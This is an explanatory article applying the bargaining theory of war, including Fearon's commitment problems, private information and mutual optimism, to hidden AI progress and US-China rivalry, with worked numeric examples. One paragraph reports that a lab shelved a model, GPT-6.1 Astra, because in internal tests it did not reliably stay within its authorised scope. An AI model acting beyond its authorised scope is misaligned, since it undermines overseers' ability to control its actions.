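# Bargaining Theory of War and AI-Driven Shifts in Power

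## Why states that could settle sometimes fight

The bargaining theory of war, in political science, treats war as a failure to agree. Two states want the same thing and each could take some of it by force, but both would lose lives and money by fighting. The puzzle is why they don't settle beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the theory its standard form, using cases such as the Russo-Japanese War and the crisis of July 1914. Writers on AI have since taken up his argument. Some of them expect AI to change the balance of power between the United States and China, perhaps quickly, and a coming change in power is one of the few things that can prevent a settlement even between calm, well-informed governments.

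### The puzzle

Fearon sorts explanations of war into three kinds. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs of war. They may be rational but selfish, and fight because soldiers and citizens will suffer those costs instead of them. Or they may properly weigh the costs to the whole state and still fight. Fearon pursued only the third explanation, although he thought selfish leadership was very important in practice.

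The restriction sets a deliberately hard test. As Slantchev (2005) explains in *Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, war is easy to account for when people are angry or make blunders. A cause that operates without either is more troubling, because no amount of goodwill or mutual understanding will remove it.

Fearon argued that a war needs further explanation even when the leaders on each side thought it a gamble worth taking. Historians often describe such a war as wanted, and many scholars believe that this is explanation enough. But whatever a war settles, both sides would have done better to reach the same settlement without the deaths and expense of fighting, even if the losses were small or the winner was delighted. Economists therefore call war inefficient *ex post*, or in hindsight. Both governments know this before they start, and the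 puzzle is why they cannot settle instead.

### A stake worth 1

Suppose states A and B dispute something with a total value of 1, such as a province. A holds a share x, and B holds the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole province with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Each side also bears a *cost of war*, cA for A and cB for B, whether it wins or loses. These costs are measured as shares of the province's total value, so a cost of 0.1 is a tenth of that value.

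On average, war is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA to A, which comes to p − cA. It is worth 1 − p − cB to B. A therefore prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than p − cA. B prefers any division that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x must lie below p + cB. Both states do better than war whenever

p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the *bargaining range*, the set of peaceful divisions that both states prefer to war. Its width is cA + cB, so the range exists as long as fighting costs something.

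If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Together they can expect 0.8 from a province worth 1, because the fighting destroys the other 0.2. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. Splitting the province 60 to 40, in line with their chances of winning, leaves each 0.1 better off than war would.

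The range's position depends on power and its width on the costs of fighting. If p rises to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A can demand much more. If p stays at 0.6 but both costs fall to 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62. A deal is still possible, but the two sides have much less room for error in finding it.

As Slantchev stresses, force shapes the outcome even when nobody uses it. Suppose p is 0.6 and A holds only 0.4 of the province, so A would rather fight than keep what it has. B knows this, and because war is worth only 0.3 to B, it hands over some land to avoid fighting. If A already holds 0.55, neither side can credibly threaten the other, because both prefer the current division to war.

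The costs of war are relative to the value of what is at stake. Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage. A government that thinks its survival is in question will count a given amount of destruction as a smaller share of what it stands to lose, which narrows the bargaining range.

Fearon needed three assumptions for the result and thought none of them particularly strong:

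- There is one true probability that A would win. Governments may hold different estimates of it, but rational ones know that both estimates cannot be right.
- Leaders do not enjoy gambling with the fate of the state. They like half the stake for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. If they positively dislike the risk, a range exists even when war costs nothing. Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception.
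- The states can divide the stake finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

### Anarchy and the profits of war

Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them, makes war possible but does not explain why states fight when they could settle. It is the traditional answer, and Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". A government still needs a reason to do something that harms itself, even when nothing prevents it. The model above has no court or police, yet it still has a bargaining range.

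A more elaborate version of the answer appeals to the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety and thereby makes its neighbour less safe, until one of them attacks. Fearon replies that if the first state foresaw that its weapons would lead to war, something must have kept it from offering a bargain instead. If it did not foresee this, the war resulted from a miscalculation, and we still need to explain why the two governments could not have corrected it by talking.

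Two states can both expect to profit from a war and still do better by settling. Expected profit, another popular explanation for war, therefore doesn't explain why they fight, because it compares war with getting nothing rather than with a deal. In Slantchev's example, two states dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65% chance of winning and would spend $2 billion on the war; B has a 35% chance and would spend $1 billion. A can expect 6.5 − 2 = $4.5 billion from fighting, and B can expect 3.5 − 1 = $2.5 billion. These profits add up to $7 billion, so the states could divide the territory peacefully, each receive as much as war would bring, and have $3 billion left over. Splitting that surplus evenly gives A $6 billion and B $4 billion.

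### Three candidate answers

So when governments fight, something must have kept them from finding a division inside the range or from trusting one they found. Fearon considered three possibilities.

*Private information* is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. *Resolve* is how much cost and risk a state will bear for what is at stake. Ignorance alone should not cause a war, since governments can talk to each other, but they have reasons to mislead. A state will get better terms if it seems stronger or more determined than it is, and revealing its war plans to prove its strength may ruin them. Honest warnings therefore sound just like bluffs. One possible result is *mutual optimism*, where the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one.

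A *commitment problem* is a situation in which both sides would gain from a deal that at least one of them would later have reason to break. It can arise even when both governments are fully informed about each other and the deal is well within the range that both prefer to war. Anarchy, the absence of an authority above states, matters here because if nobody can enforce the deal, the side that expects to lose from a later breach has reason to refuse it now. *Verification*, which means using agreed methods to check that the other side is keeping to an agreement, can expose a breach early, but the temptation to break the agreement may remain.

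*Issue indivisibility* means that the parties can neither share what is at stake nor compensate each other for it. Fearon's example is the question of which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He considered this the weakest of the three explanations, because states can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other matters, take turns or even draw lots. Slantchev adds that calling something indivisible is often a tactic, as when a leader declares a city eternal and inseparable from the nation in the hope that the other side will give way. The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that the underlying problem in such cases is commitment.

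Slantchev also lists the cost of peace as a reason for war. A state may be able to protect itself against a stronger rival by arming heavily for years, but find this more expensive than fighting now. His example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. He argues that Mao intervened partly because an American army on the Yalu river would have forced a poor country to stay on a permanent war footing. Slantchev concedes that this still involves a commitment problem, since the state wouldn't need to arm if it could trust its rival's promises.

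Governments always have secrets and can never fully bind themselves to an agreement, yet most of them are at peace most of the time. Fearon accepted that these constant conditions cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. The difference depends on quantities that vary, such as how fast power is shifting and how much a war would cost relative to the stake. Any argument that AI makes war more likely has to be about its effect on those quantities.

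### Preventive and preemptive war

A *preventive war* is one that a state begins to stop a future loss of relative power. The state that starts it is the *declining state*, and its target is the *rising state*. Slantchev's main example is the Peloponnesian War. The historian Thucydides judged that Sparta chose that war in 432 BC out of alarm at the growth of Athens. Athens was not about to march on Sparta. In Fearon's version of the argument, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival has grown. It need not fear an attack, even in the distant future.

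A *preemptive war* is one that a state starts because it expects an attack soon and would gain by striking first. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Each would rather both live than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The danger comes entirely from the advantage of striking first, so it would exist even if the two always stayed equally matched.

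Preventive and preemptive wars both result from commitment problems. Fearon thought preventive wars had been more common, and he cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as one. A strike on a rival's AI laboratories to keep it from pulling ahead next year would be preventive, even if the decision were rushed. It would be preemptive only if the attacker believed that the rival was about to strike.

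### AI in the model

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI more strictly in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, as AI that does most such tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The *AI takeoff* is the period when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give governments time to adapt. A fast one might follow if AI systems took over improving AI, with each generation building a better one. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

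A *decisive strategic advantage* is the ability of one state to impose its will on all others and to keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI could deliver it. The leading state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation below a disastrous level, and its main rivals may have a *secure second strike*, meaning nuclear forces able to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. But they argue that belief in such an advantage may be dangerous even if the advantage is impossible. This fits the theory, since governments bargain based on the power they think their rivals have or will soon have. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly worries that either Washington or Beijing might come to fear subjugation if it thought the other was close to superintelligence. Governments can also underestimate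 AI. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely.

The model can represent at least three disputes between the United States and China. The most familiar is over Taiwan, whose status Beijing and Washington have contested for decades and whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Sovereignty cannot be divided, but the two governments can bargain over the extent of arms sales, military deployments and official contacts. The second dispute is over control of advanced chips. Washington restricts their sale to China, and the governments can bargain over how many chips are sold, how powerful they are, and who may buy them. The third is over how far and how fast each state may develop AI, and what it may do with the result.

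Unlike an ordinary province, chips and AI development may be a source of the power that decides how they are divided. Fearon saw the same difficulty in strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a concession improves the other side's odds of winning a later war. In the notation above, a change in x changes p, so a state that gives up a little cannot be sure of keeping the rest.

Racing, sabotage and war are also distinct. Racing means using money and talent to get ahead, and it harms nobody directly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, uses game theory to model the race between the two countries as a series of strategic interactions. Sabotage means covertly damaging the rival's programme, for instance through a cyberattack on its data centres. War is the open use of armed force, which includes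 a missile strike on a data centre even if the attacker hopes to avoid further fighting.

The bargaining theory explains war, and evidence of an AI race does not show that war is likely. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite this as one sign that many Americans believe a race is under way, though they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Neither observation establishes what either government would fight over. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades without going to war with each other. A race may still lead to war, by shifting power or by hiding how much power each side has, but that link needs its own argument. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*,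 a collection to which Fearon contributed, Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues ask whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

The simple model makes several assumptions that AI might undermine, and later sections relax them one at a time. It assumes that both states have the same estimate of p, which is doubtful when the relevant capabilities are inside a data centre and have never been tested in combat. It keeps p constant, whereas a fast takeoff would change it within years or months. It fixes cA and cB, although machines may lower the costs of fighting and may give an advantage to the side that strikes first. It also treats each state as a single actor that bears all the costs of a war. Fearon recognised the importance of this last assumption, remarking that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate but cumbersome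 name for his subject.

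## Hidden AI progress and the incentive to mislead

Suppose state A cannot tell whether state B has made a breakthrough in military AI. A would win a war against B with probability pH if B has no breakthrough, and with a lower probability, pL, if it does. B knows which is true, but this private information alone should not lead to war. A must also find it worthwhile to gamble that B has no breakthrough, and B must have some reason not to correct A's mistake.

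### The trade-off between risk and return

In the simplest version of the gamble, A demands a share x of the stake and B either accepts or fights. B will accept any demand up to p + cB, the top of the bargaining range. A strong B, which has the breakthrough, therefore accepts up to pL + cB, and a weak B accepts up to pH + cB. That leaves A with two sensible choices:

- The safe demand is pL + cB. B accepts it whether strong or weak, so A gets that share for certain.
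- The risky demand is pH + cB. A weak B accepts it. A strong B fights, and the war is worth only pL − cA to A.

Anything in between is as likely to cause war as the risky demand, and it brings A less if B accepts.

Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B is weak. On average the risky demand is worth q(pH + cB) + (1 − q)(pL − cA). A prefers it when that is more than pL + cB, which simplifies to

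q > (cA + cB) / (pH − pL + cA + cB).

If pH is 0.7, pL is 0.4 and war costs each side 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose A is 60% sure that B is weak. The safe demand gives A 0.5. The risky demand gives it 0.8 if B is weak and 0.3 if B is strong, or 0.6 on average. So A makes the risky demand, and war comes with probability 0.4, even though A knows the safe demand would certainly have kept the peace.

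This choice is commonly called the risk-return trade-off, as in Tarar and Leventoğlu's *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (2008). Fearon described it as a land grab in which taking more makes B more likely to fight but leaves A better off if B gives way.

The threshold falls as the hidden breakthrough becomes more important. If the breakthrough would cut A's chance of winning to 0.2 instead of 0.4, A gambles once it is about 29% sure that B is weak. If it would cut A's chance only to 0.6, A needs to be 67% sure, so it plays safe if it is only 60% sure. Secrets about minor improvements in AI are therefore much less dangerous than secrets about capabilities that could decide a war.

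The two states can also agree exactly on who would win and still fight, because A may not know how much B is willing to suffer. Suppose B's cost of war is either low (cL) or high (cH), and let q now be the probability that it is high. The same steps show that A gambles when q is above (cA + cL) / (cA + cH), a threshold that doesn't depend on the balance of power. If A's cost is 0.1 and B's is either 0.05 or 0.3, the threshold is 0.375. Fearon used this possibility to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that states that agree on their relative strength are very unlikely to fight.

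A model like this gives the probability of war but cannot predict which crises will end in war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, A makes the same demand for the same reasons whether B is weak or strong.

### What a rival can see of an AI programme

Some parts of an AI programme are too big to hide, and others fit on a hard drive.

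| Part of the programme | What a rival can observe | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The output and sales of a few manufacturers | Who is using the chips, and where |
| Data centres | Construction and electricity use | What the computers are doing |
| Models | Anything the laboratory has released | Unreleased models, and what released ones can do without their safeguards |
| Algorithms | Published research | Methods the laboratory keeps to itself |
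| Military use | Exercises, budgets and equipment on display | How much AI would help in combat |

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage discusses the first four of these in his chapter of the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues. He expects governments to know roughly how much computing power their rivals own, since few companies make advanced chips and a large data centre takes a lot of money and electricity. But he thinks even an exact map of the world's chips would leave important things unknown. A company may be using a data centre in another country. The same computers can do civilian or military work, and outsiders probably cannot tell which. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware. If B's secret methods are three times as efficient as A supposes, B's data centre can do the work of one three times the size, and satellite photographs would not reveal the difference.

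The political scientist Sarah Kreps, another contributor, contrasts this with nuclear weapons. The superpowers could count missiles, but much AI progress is in private code and datasets. How well a military uses AI is also hard to judge. A country's laboratories may have an excellent model that its armed forces have barely begun to use, or its forces may be getting more out of an ordinary model than anyone abroad realises.

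Visible signs of strength can also mislead. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships. The Soviet navy crowded its decks with missiles and antennae, while the Americans stored their missiles inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive. Similarly, a state that builds enormous data centres may look stronger in AI than a rival whose systems are better but less visible.

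Released models are a poor guide to what a laboratory has. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A week or so earlier, Reuters had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model that OpenAI did release, GPT-6 Astra, refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. A foreign government that judged American AI by the public version would underestimate it. However, OpenAI or the press disclosed each of these models, so the cases are evidence that laboratories hold more than they release, but not that anyone has kept a decisive advance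 completely secret.

A rival state may learn secrets that are kept from the public. Brundage cites a RAND study which found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state hackers. He also mentions reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. If Chinese intelligence has good access to American laboratories and American intelligence lacks the same access in China, Washington has more reason than Beijing to worry about hidden progress.

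### Why B doesn't simply tell the truth

If A asks B how strong it is, a weak B has a reason to lie. In the example, it keeps 0.2 of the stake if A makes the risky demand and 0.5 if A makes the safe one, so it would gain 0.3 by persuading A that it was strong. Fearon analyzed a version of the model in which B can make any announcement before A acts. If B faces no penalty for lying, it will always say whatever leads A to demand least, so A learns nothing and the risk of war stays the same.

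In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed few minds in Berlin. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly he was backing Austria, because the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor to its own Social Democrats and to the British. He also avoided asking London directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become hard for anyone to back down.

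Claims about AI are especially easy to discount. A company that says it has an extraordinary unreleased model may be trying to impress investors, and its government may be happy to let foreigners believe it.

A state can make its claims more credible by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would not want to do, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. But such signals often work because they raise the risk of war. Tarar and Leventoğlu studied leaders who promise their public a certain share of the stake and would suffer politically for accepting less. In their model, a determined leader can prove his determination only by promising so much that no division remains that both sides prefer to war, because a less determined leader would copy a smaller promise. The other side then learns that he is determined, but the two sides still fight.

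Spending on AI has a different weakness as a signal. Building a $50 billion data centre proves that a state can afford one, but not that it has better algorithms or that its generals know how to use them.

### When showing a capability destroys it

A state can sometimes prove its strength without sacrificing anything. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives the example of Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862. Confederate officers told the Union commander, John Wilder, that an overwhelming force surrounded him. Wilder had heard this before and would not believe it without seeing for himself, so they let him ride along their lines and count the guns. He then surrendered without another battle.

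If bluffing were the only obstacle, rides like Wilder's would solve it, because strong states would show their strength and everyone would conclude that a state which refused was weak. But Lindsey argues that both strong and weak states may refuse, because an opponent who doesn't know their plans may prepare for the wrong attack.

To illustrate his argument, suppose B's best plan of attack would win with probability 0.8 if A didn't expect it but only 0.4 if A prepared for it. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If B reveals the plan, A prepares, and they can settle peacefully with B getting 0.4. If B says nothing and fights, it gets 0.7 when A guesses wrong and 0.3 when A guesses right. B does better by keeping quiet and fighting if the chance that A guesses wrong is more than one in four.

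A weak B may want to hide its weakness so that A wastes forces guarding against an attack that B could never make. In 1943 the Allies pretended to have an army ready to invade Greece, which drew some German forces away from Sicily, the real target. So a war may begin when A overestimates B as well as when A underestimates it. A is willing to concede more when it fears B, but in Lindsey's model the concessions are sometimes too small to make up for what B expects to gain from A's misplaced defences.

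China's intervention in Korea in 1950 is a good example of a strong state hiding its strength. According to Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), American leaders wanted to unify Korea without fighting China. They looked for troop movements from the air, watched Beijing for signs of air-raid preparations and asked allies what they had heard. They found nothing and invaded the North. More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed into Korea, marching at night. Revealing them would probably have stopped the Americans at the 38th parallel, but it might instead have led to a massive air attack on troops who had no air cover. The Chinese government chose to keep them hidden, which made war likely but preserved the advantage of surprise.

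Green and Long study clandestine capabilities, their term for military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) begins with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet announced it. A deterrent can't work if the rival doesn't know about it, but if a state reveals how it could defeat its rival, the rival can take countermeasures. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability if they might be able to duplicate it or if they doubt that the rival could counter it.

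The main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. According to Holmes, Soviet submarines withdrew to protected waters near home as Western detection improved. The prospect of such a response makes a state hesitate to reveal what it can do.

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in the software that runs a rival's air defences. The flaw is useful only until the rival repairs it, and a demonstration would show the rival where to look. But the system's general ability to find flaws is much harder to counter. A government could demonstrate that ability by publishing a hundred flaws in commercial software while keeping those in military software secret. Holmes recommends that states in general make this kind of compromise, letting others know what their forces can do but hiding the technical details. He adds that under complete secrecy, forces may use a weapon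 badly because they have never practised with it in realistic conditions.

Algorithms are harder to show safely. A rival that learns how a new training method works can copy it, and its researchers may work out where to look just from knowing that the method exists. Releasing a model is the closest thing in AI to Wilder's ride, since the rival can test the model for itself. But if the laboratory publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the rival can also keep a copy of the model.

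### Arming in secret

So far we have treated B's strength as given and unknown to A, but B chose how much to invest in it. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), whose work Lindsey discusses, studied two states that start with no secrets and then each decide how much to arm. They found that each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though the uncertainty may lead to war.

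A simplified version of the argument uses the same numbers as before. Suppose B starts out weak and can make itself strong by spending 0.06 of the stake on a secret AI programme. If A were certain that B had done this, it would make the safe demand, and B would keep 0.5. But A would make that demand even if its belief were wrong, so B could skip the programme and save the money. If A were certain that B had not armed, it would make the risky demand. B would keep only 0.2 by accepting, but if it had secretly armed, it could fight and get 0.5, or 0.44 after paying for the programme. So whichever choice A expects, B does better by making the other.

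The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. B arms with probability 0.6, which leaves A exactly at its threshold of 0.4. A makes the risky demand with probability 0.2, which leaves B no better off arming than not. Each side is uncertain only about what the other has chosen to hide, but war still follows when A makes the risky demand and B has armed, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

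Meirowitz and Sartori also found that peace returns if states can reveal their military strength perfectly. This condition is hard to meet with AI, since B could open its data centres to visitors and still hide its best algorithms. Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *Known Unknowns* that when a state can invest in secret, its rival may strike without conclusive evidence, so A might attack before it knows whether B has armed at all.

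### Is a fast race safer than a long one?

Kreps argues that if uncertainty is so dangerous, it might be better to get through the uncertain period quickly. She thinks the greatest danger is a long stretch before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or how they would react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the period, and governments would be less likely to miscalculate if they could follow each other's progress.

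It matters a great deal whether rivals can follow each other's progress. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see roughly how well each other's systems perform and how much computing power went into training them, but not the code. She suggests that they track chips and energy use, and open some hardware to audit. She admits that a state that opens up alone may end up at a disadvantage, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. But she argues that states can become more open in small steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

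Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, though he doesn't respond to her directly. Companies that fear losing the race cut corners. By 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He expects similar behaviour from states as they put AI into their armed forces. The superpowers had years to develop the ideas and agreements that made the Cold War less dangerous. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a government that feared its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might strike on incomplete information.

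They also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, states do not face the long wait that worries Kreps, and speeding up would save little time.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. If each year of uncertainty carries a 3% risk of war, the total risk is about 26% over ten years and about 9% over three. But if going faster raises the yearly risk to 10%, the total over three years is about 27%, so the shorter period is no safer. Kreps gives good reasons to want a shorter period of uncertainty, but she doesn't show that the yearly risk would stay low during a race.

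The bargaining model gives some reason to think it would rise. A secret lead of six months may make little difference on the battlefield when progress is slow, but when progress is fast it could make B far stronger than B looks. That widens the gap between pH and pL and makes A more likely to gamble. Openness would narrow the gap, but states in a close race have more to lose by being open. Mitre and colleagues identify whether competition makes transparency less likely as a central question in the dispute.

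Most of Kreps's argument therefore supports transparency more than speed. Even a transparent race would leave commitment problems unsolved. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's main explanations to AI and treats commitment problems as the greater danger. Transparency may not even produce agreement about the current balance of power, because two governments can look at the same test results and disagree about what they would mean in a war.

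## Mutual optimism about untested AI capabilities

In the examples of hidden progress so far, B knew its own strength and A had to guess it. But both sides may have to guess their own strength, and both may guess too high. The historian Geoffrey Blainey put this kind of optimism at the centre of his explanation of war. *Causes of War*, a survey by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), quotes a passage in which he compares diplomats to merchants. Each government has something like a buying price and a selling price for a concession, and sometimes the prices are too far apart for a deal because the governments have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power".

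### When optimism closes the bargaining range

Suppose A puts its own chance of victory at a, and B puts its own at b. A will not accept less than a − cA, and B will not accept less than b − cB. No settlement can satisfy both if these minimum demands add up to more than the whole stake, which happens when

a + b > 1 + cA + cB.

If war costs each side 0.1, the two sides can reach a deal as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.2. If A puts its chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.55, the total is 1.15. At least one of them must be wrong, since their true chances add up to 1, but they can still agree because A will settle for 0.5 and B for 0.45. If the estimates rise to 0.7 and 0.65, the total is 1.35. A then insists on at least 0.6 and B on at least 0.55, and no division gives both of them enough.

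Mutual optimism can rule out a deal even when the weaker side doesn't expect to win. Slantchev gives the example of Melos, a neutral island where an Athenian army landed in 416 BC to demand surrender and tribute. The Melians knew they were heavily outnumbered, but hoped that the gods and the Spartans would help them. They offered friendly neutrality, which the Athenians thought was too little. If war had costs of 0.1 for each side, there would have been no acceptable deal if Athens put its chance of winning at 0.95 and Melos put its own at 0.3. No help came, and the Athenians took the city, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

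### Should a rival's willingness to fight change your mind?

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism would never lead rational states to war, because each would learn from the other's willingness to fight. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

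Neither Alice nor Bob ever plays, because each can infer something about the other's roll from the other's agreement to play. Judging by her own roll alone, Alice should play with a 4, 5 or 6, since she is then more likely to win than to lose. But Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then tie at best, and she should decline. Bob will also decline with a 4, so his agreement now means a 5 or a 6, and Alice shouldn't play with a 5 either. If both would play only with a 6, they would tie and both lose the fee, so they should decline with a 6 too.

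The proof for states is similar. Fey and Ramsay assume a *common prior*, meaning that the two governments start with the same beliefs and differ only because they receive different information. When war is about to begin, both governments know that they are in one of the circumstances in which their strategies lead to war. Averaged across all those circumstances, A's and B's chances of victory must add up to 1. Their shares of a settlement also add up to 1, and war has costs, so war cannot be better than the settlement for both. Fey and Ramsay show that this holds even if leaders sometimes ignore unwelcome news.

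The proof also depends on assumptions about how the crisis works. Either state can choose a settlement instead of war, even at the last moment, and the terms are the same whoever asks for it. War is also common knowledge before it starts, meaning that each government knows it is coming, knows that the other knows, and so on. Fey and Ramsay chose this setting to test whether optimism alone could cause war, and didn't claim that all crises are like this.

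Four years later, Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that Fey and Ramsay's result depended entirely on the hotline. Suppose A and B are equally strong and war costs each of them 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The proposed settlement gives A 0.8 and B only 0.2. B would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules A can choose the settlement and B must accept it. The rules therefore prevent war even when both sides know everything. In a real crisis, A would have to offer B at least 0.25 to keep the peace.

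They also argue that a crisis differs from a bet. Alice has no reason to agree to the dice game with a bad roll, so her agreement is good evidence that she rolled well. But a weak state in a crisis may bluff, so B cannot conclude from A's threats that A is strong.

Slantchev and Tarar argue that optimism leads to war through the trade-off between risk and return, because an optimistic A makes a risky demand that a strong B refuses. Fey and Ramsay had objected that A is no longer optimistic by then, since it learns of its mistake from the refusal. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this is true only if B has two possible levels of strength. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and war costs each side 0.1. A thinks the weakest level is about 47% likely, the middle about 33% and the strongest 20%. It offers B 0.15, which only the weakest B would accept. After a refusal, A knows that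 B is not at the weakest level, but it still thinks the strongest is only 37.5% likely. Given another chance, A would offer 0.4, and the strongest B would refuse that too.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, dropped the assumption that either side can impose peace. But they rejected Slantchev and Tarar's use of the word "mutual", because only one side in that model had secrets. They found that when both sides have secrets and either can start a war, war can happen without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism need not lead to war. They argue that one optimistic state is enough to create a risk of war, and compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light may be on when both are in, but one is enough to switch it on.

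A state might also stay confident when its rival chooses to fight, because it can't tell why the rival made that choice. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that a government may fight because it expects to win or because it cares so much about the stake that it will accept poor odds. In July 1914, Debs argues, Russian officials had little confidence in victory but were determined to fight anyway. When Russia mobilised, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated, since each thought the decision justified their own plans to attack.

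Much of this dispute is about what counts as mutual optimism. Nobody in it denies that secrets can lead to war. As Baliga and Sjöström explain, if two states are uncertain only about each other's willingness to bear the costs of war, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to their military strength and both will accept. But if they have private information about military strength itself, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, a result that Fey and Ramsay's later work helped to establish. A strong state has to get more than a weak one, so a weak state will claim to be strong unless doing so carries some risk of war. Secret AI capabilities create this harder problem because they are private information about military strength.

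### Different models of war

Both sides of the dispute kept the assumption of a common prior. Without it, Fey and Ramsay's argument no longer works in general, as they acknowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob examine the same bent coin, and Alice thinks the bend favours heads while Bob thinks it favours tails. Each is willing to bet against the other, and neither has any reason to reconsider when the other accepts, because each already knows what the other thinks and believes it is wrong.

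The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam applied this idea to war in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). In their model, two nations bargain while disagreeing about which of them would win a fight to the finish. They disagree because each interprets the evidence through its own understanding of how wars are won, not because either has secret information. Fey and Ramsay objected that there was no need to abandon the usual assumption, but Smith and Stam (2006) disagreed.

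The source of A's confidence affects what diplomacy can achieve. If A is confident because of a secret, it could in principle remove the disagreement by revealing the secret, although it may have good reasons not to. If A is confident because of its doctrine, B may already have read the doctrine and found it unconvincing, in which case more openness would do little good.

Fey and Ramsay object that differing priors don't explain where the disagreement comes from. They also prove that any such model is equivalent to one in which states share a prior but reason badly about what they learn, so the choice between the two is largely a matter of taste. The objection has some force, because an analyst can explain any war after the fact by supposing that the two governments' beliefs differed enough. The explanation is useful only if there is some independent reason to expect them to disagree.

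Jonathan Kirshner argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000), a critique of Fearon, that experts who have all the same facts can still disagree about who would win a war. Fearon's rational leaders know that two conflicting estimates cannot both be right, but that doesn't tell them whose is wrong. War is complicated enough that two competent general staffs can weigh morale, logistics and technology differently and reach different conclusions without either being unreasonable.

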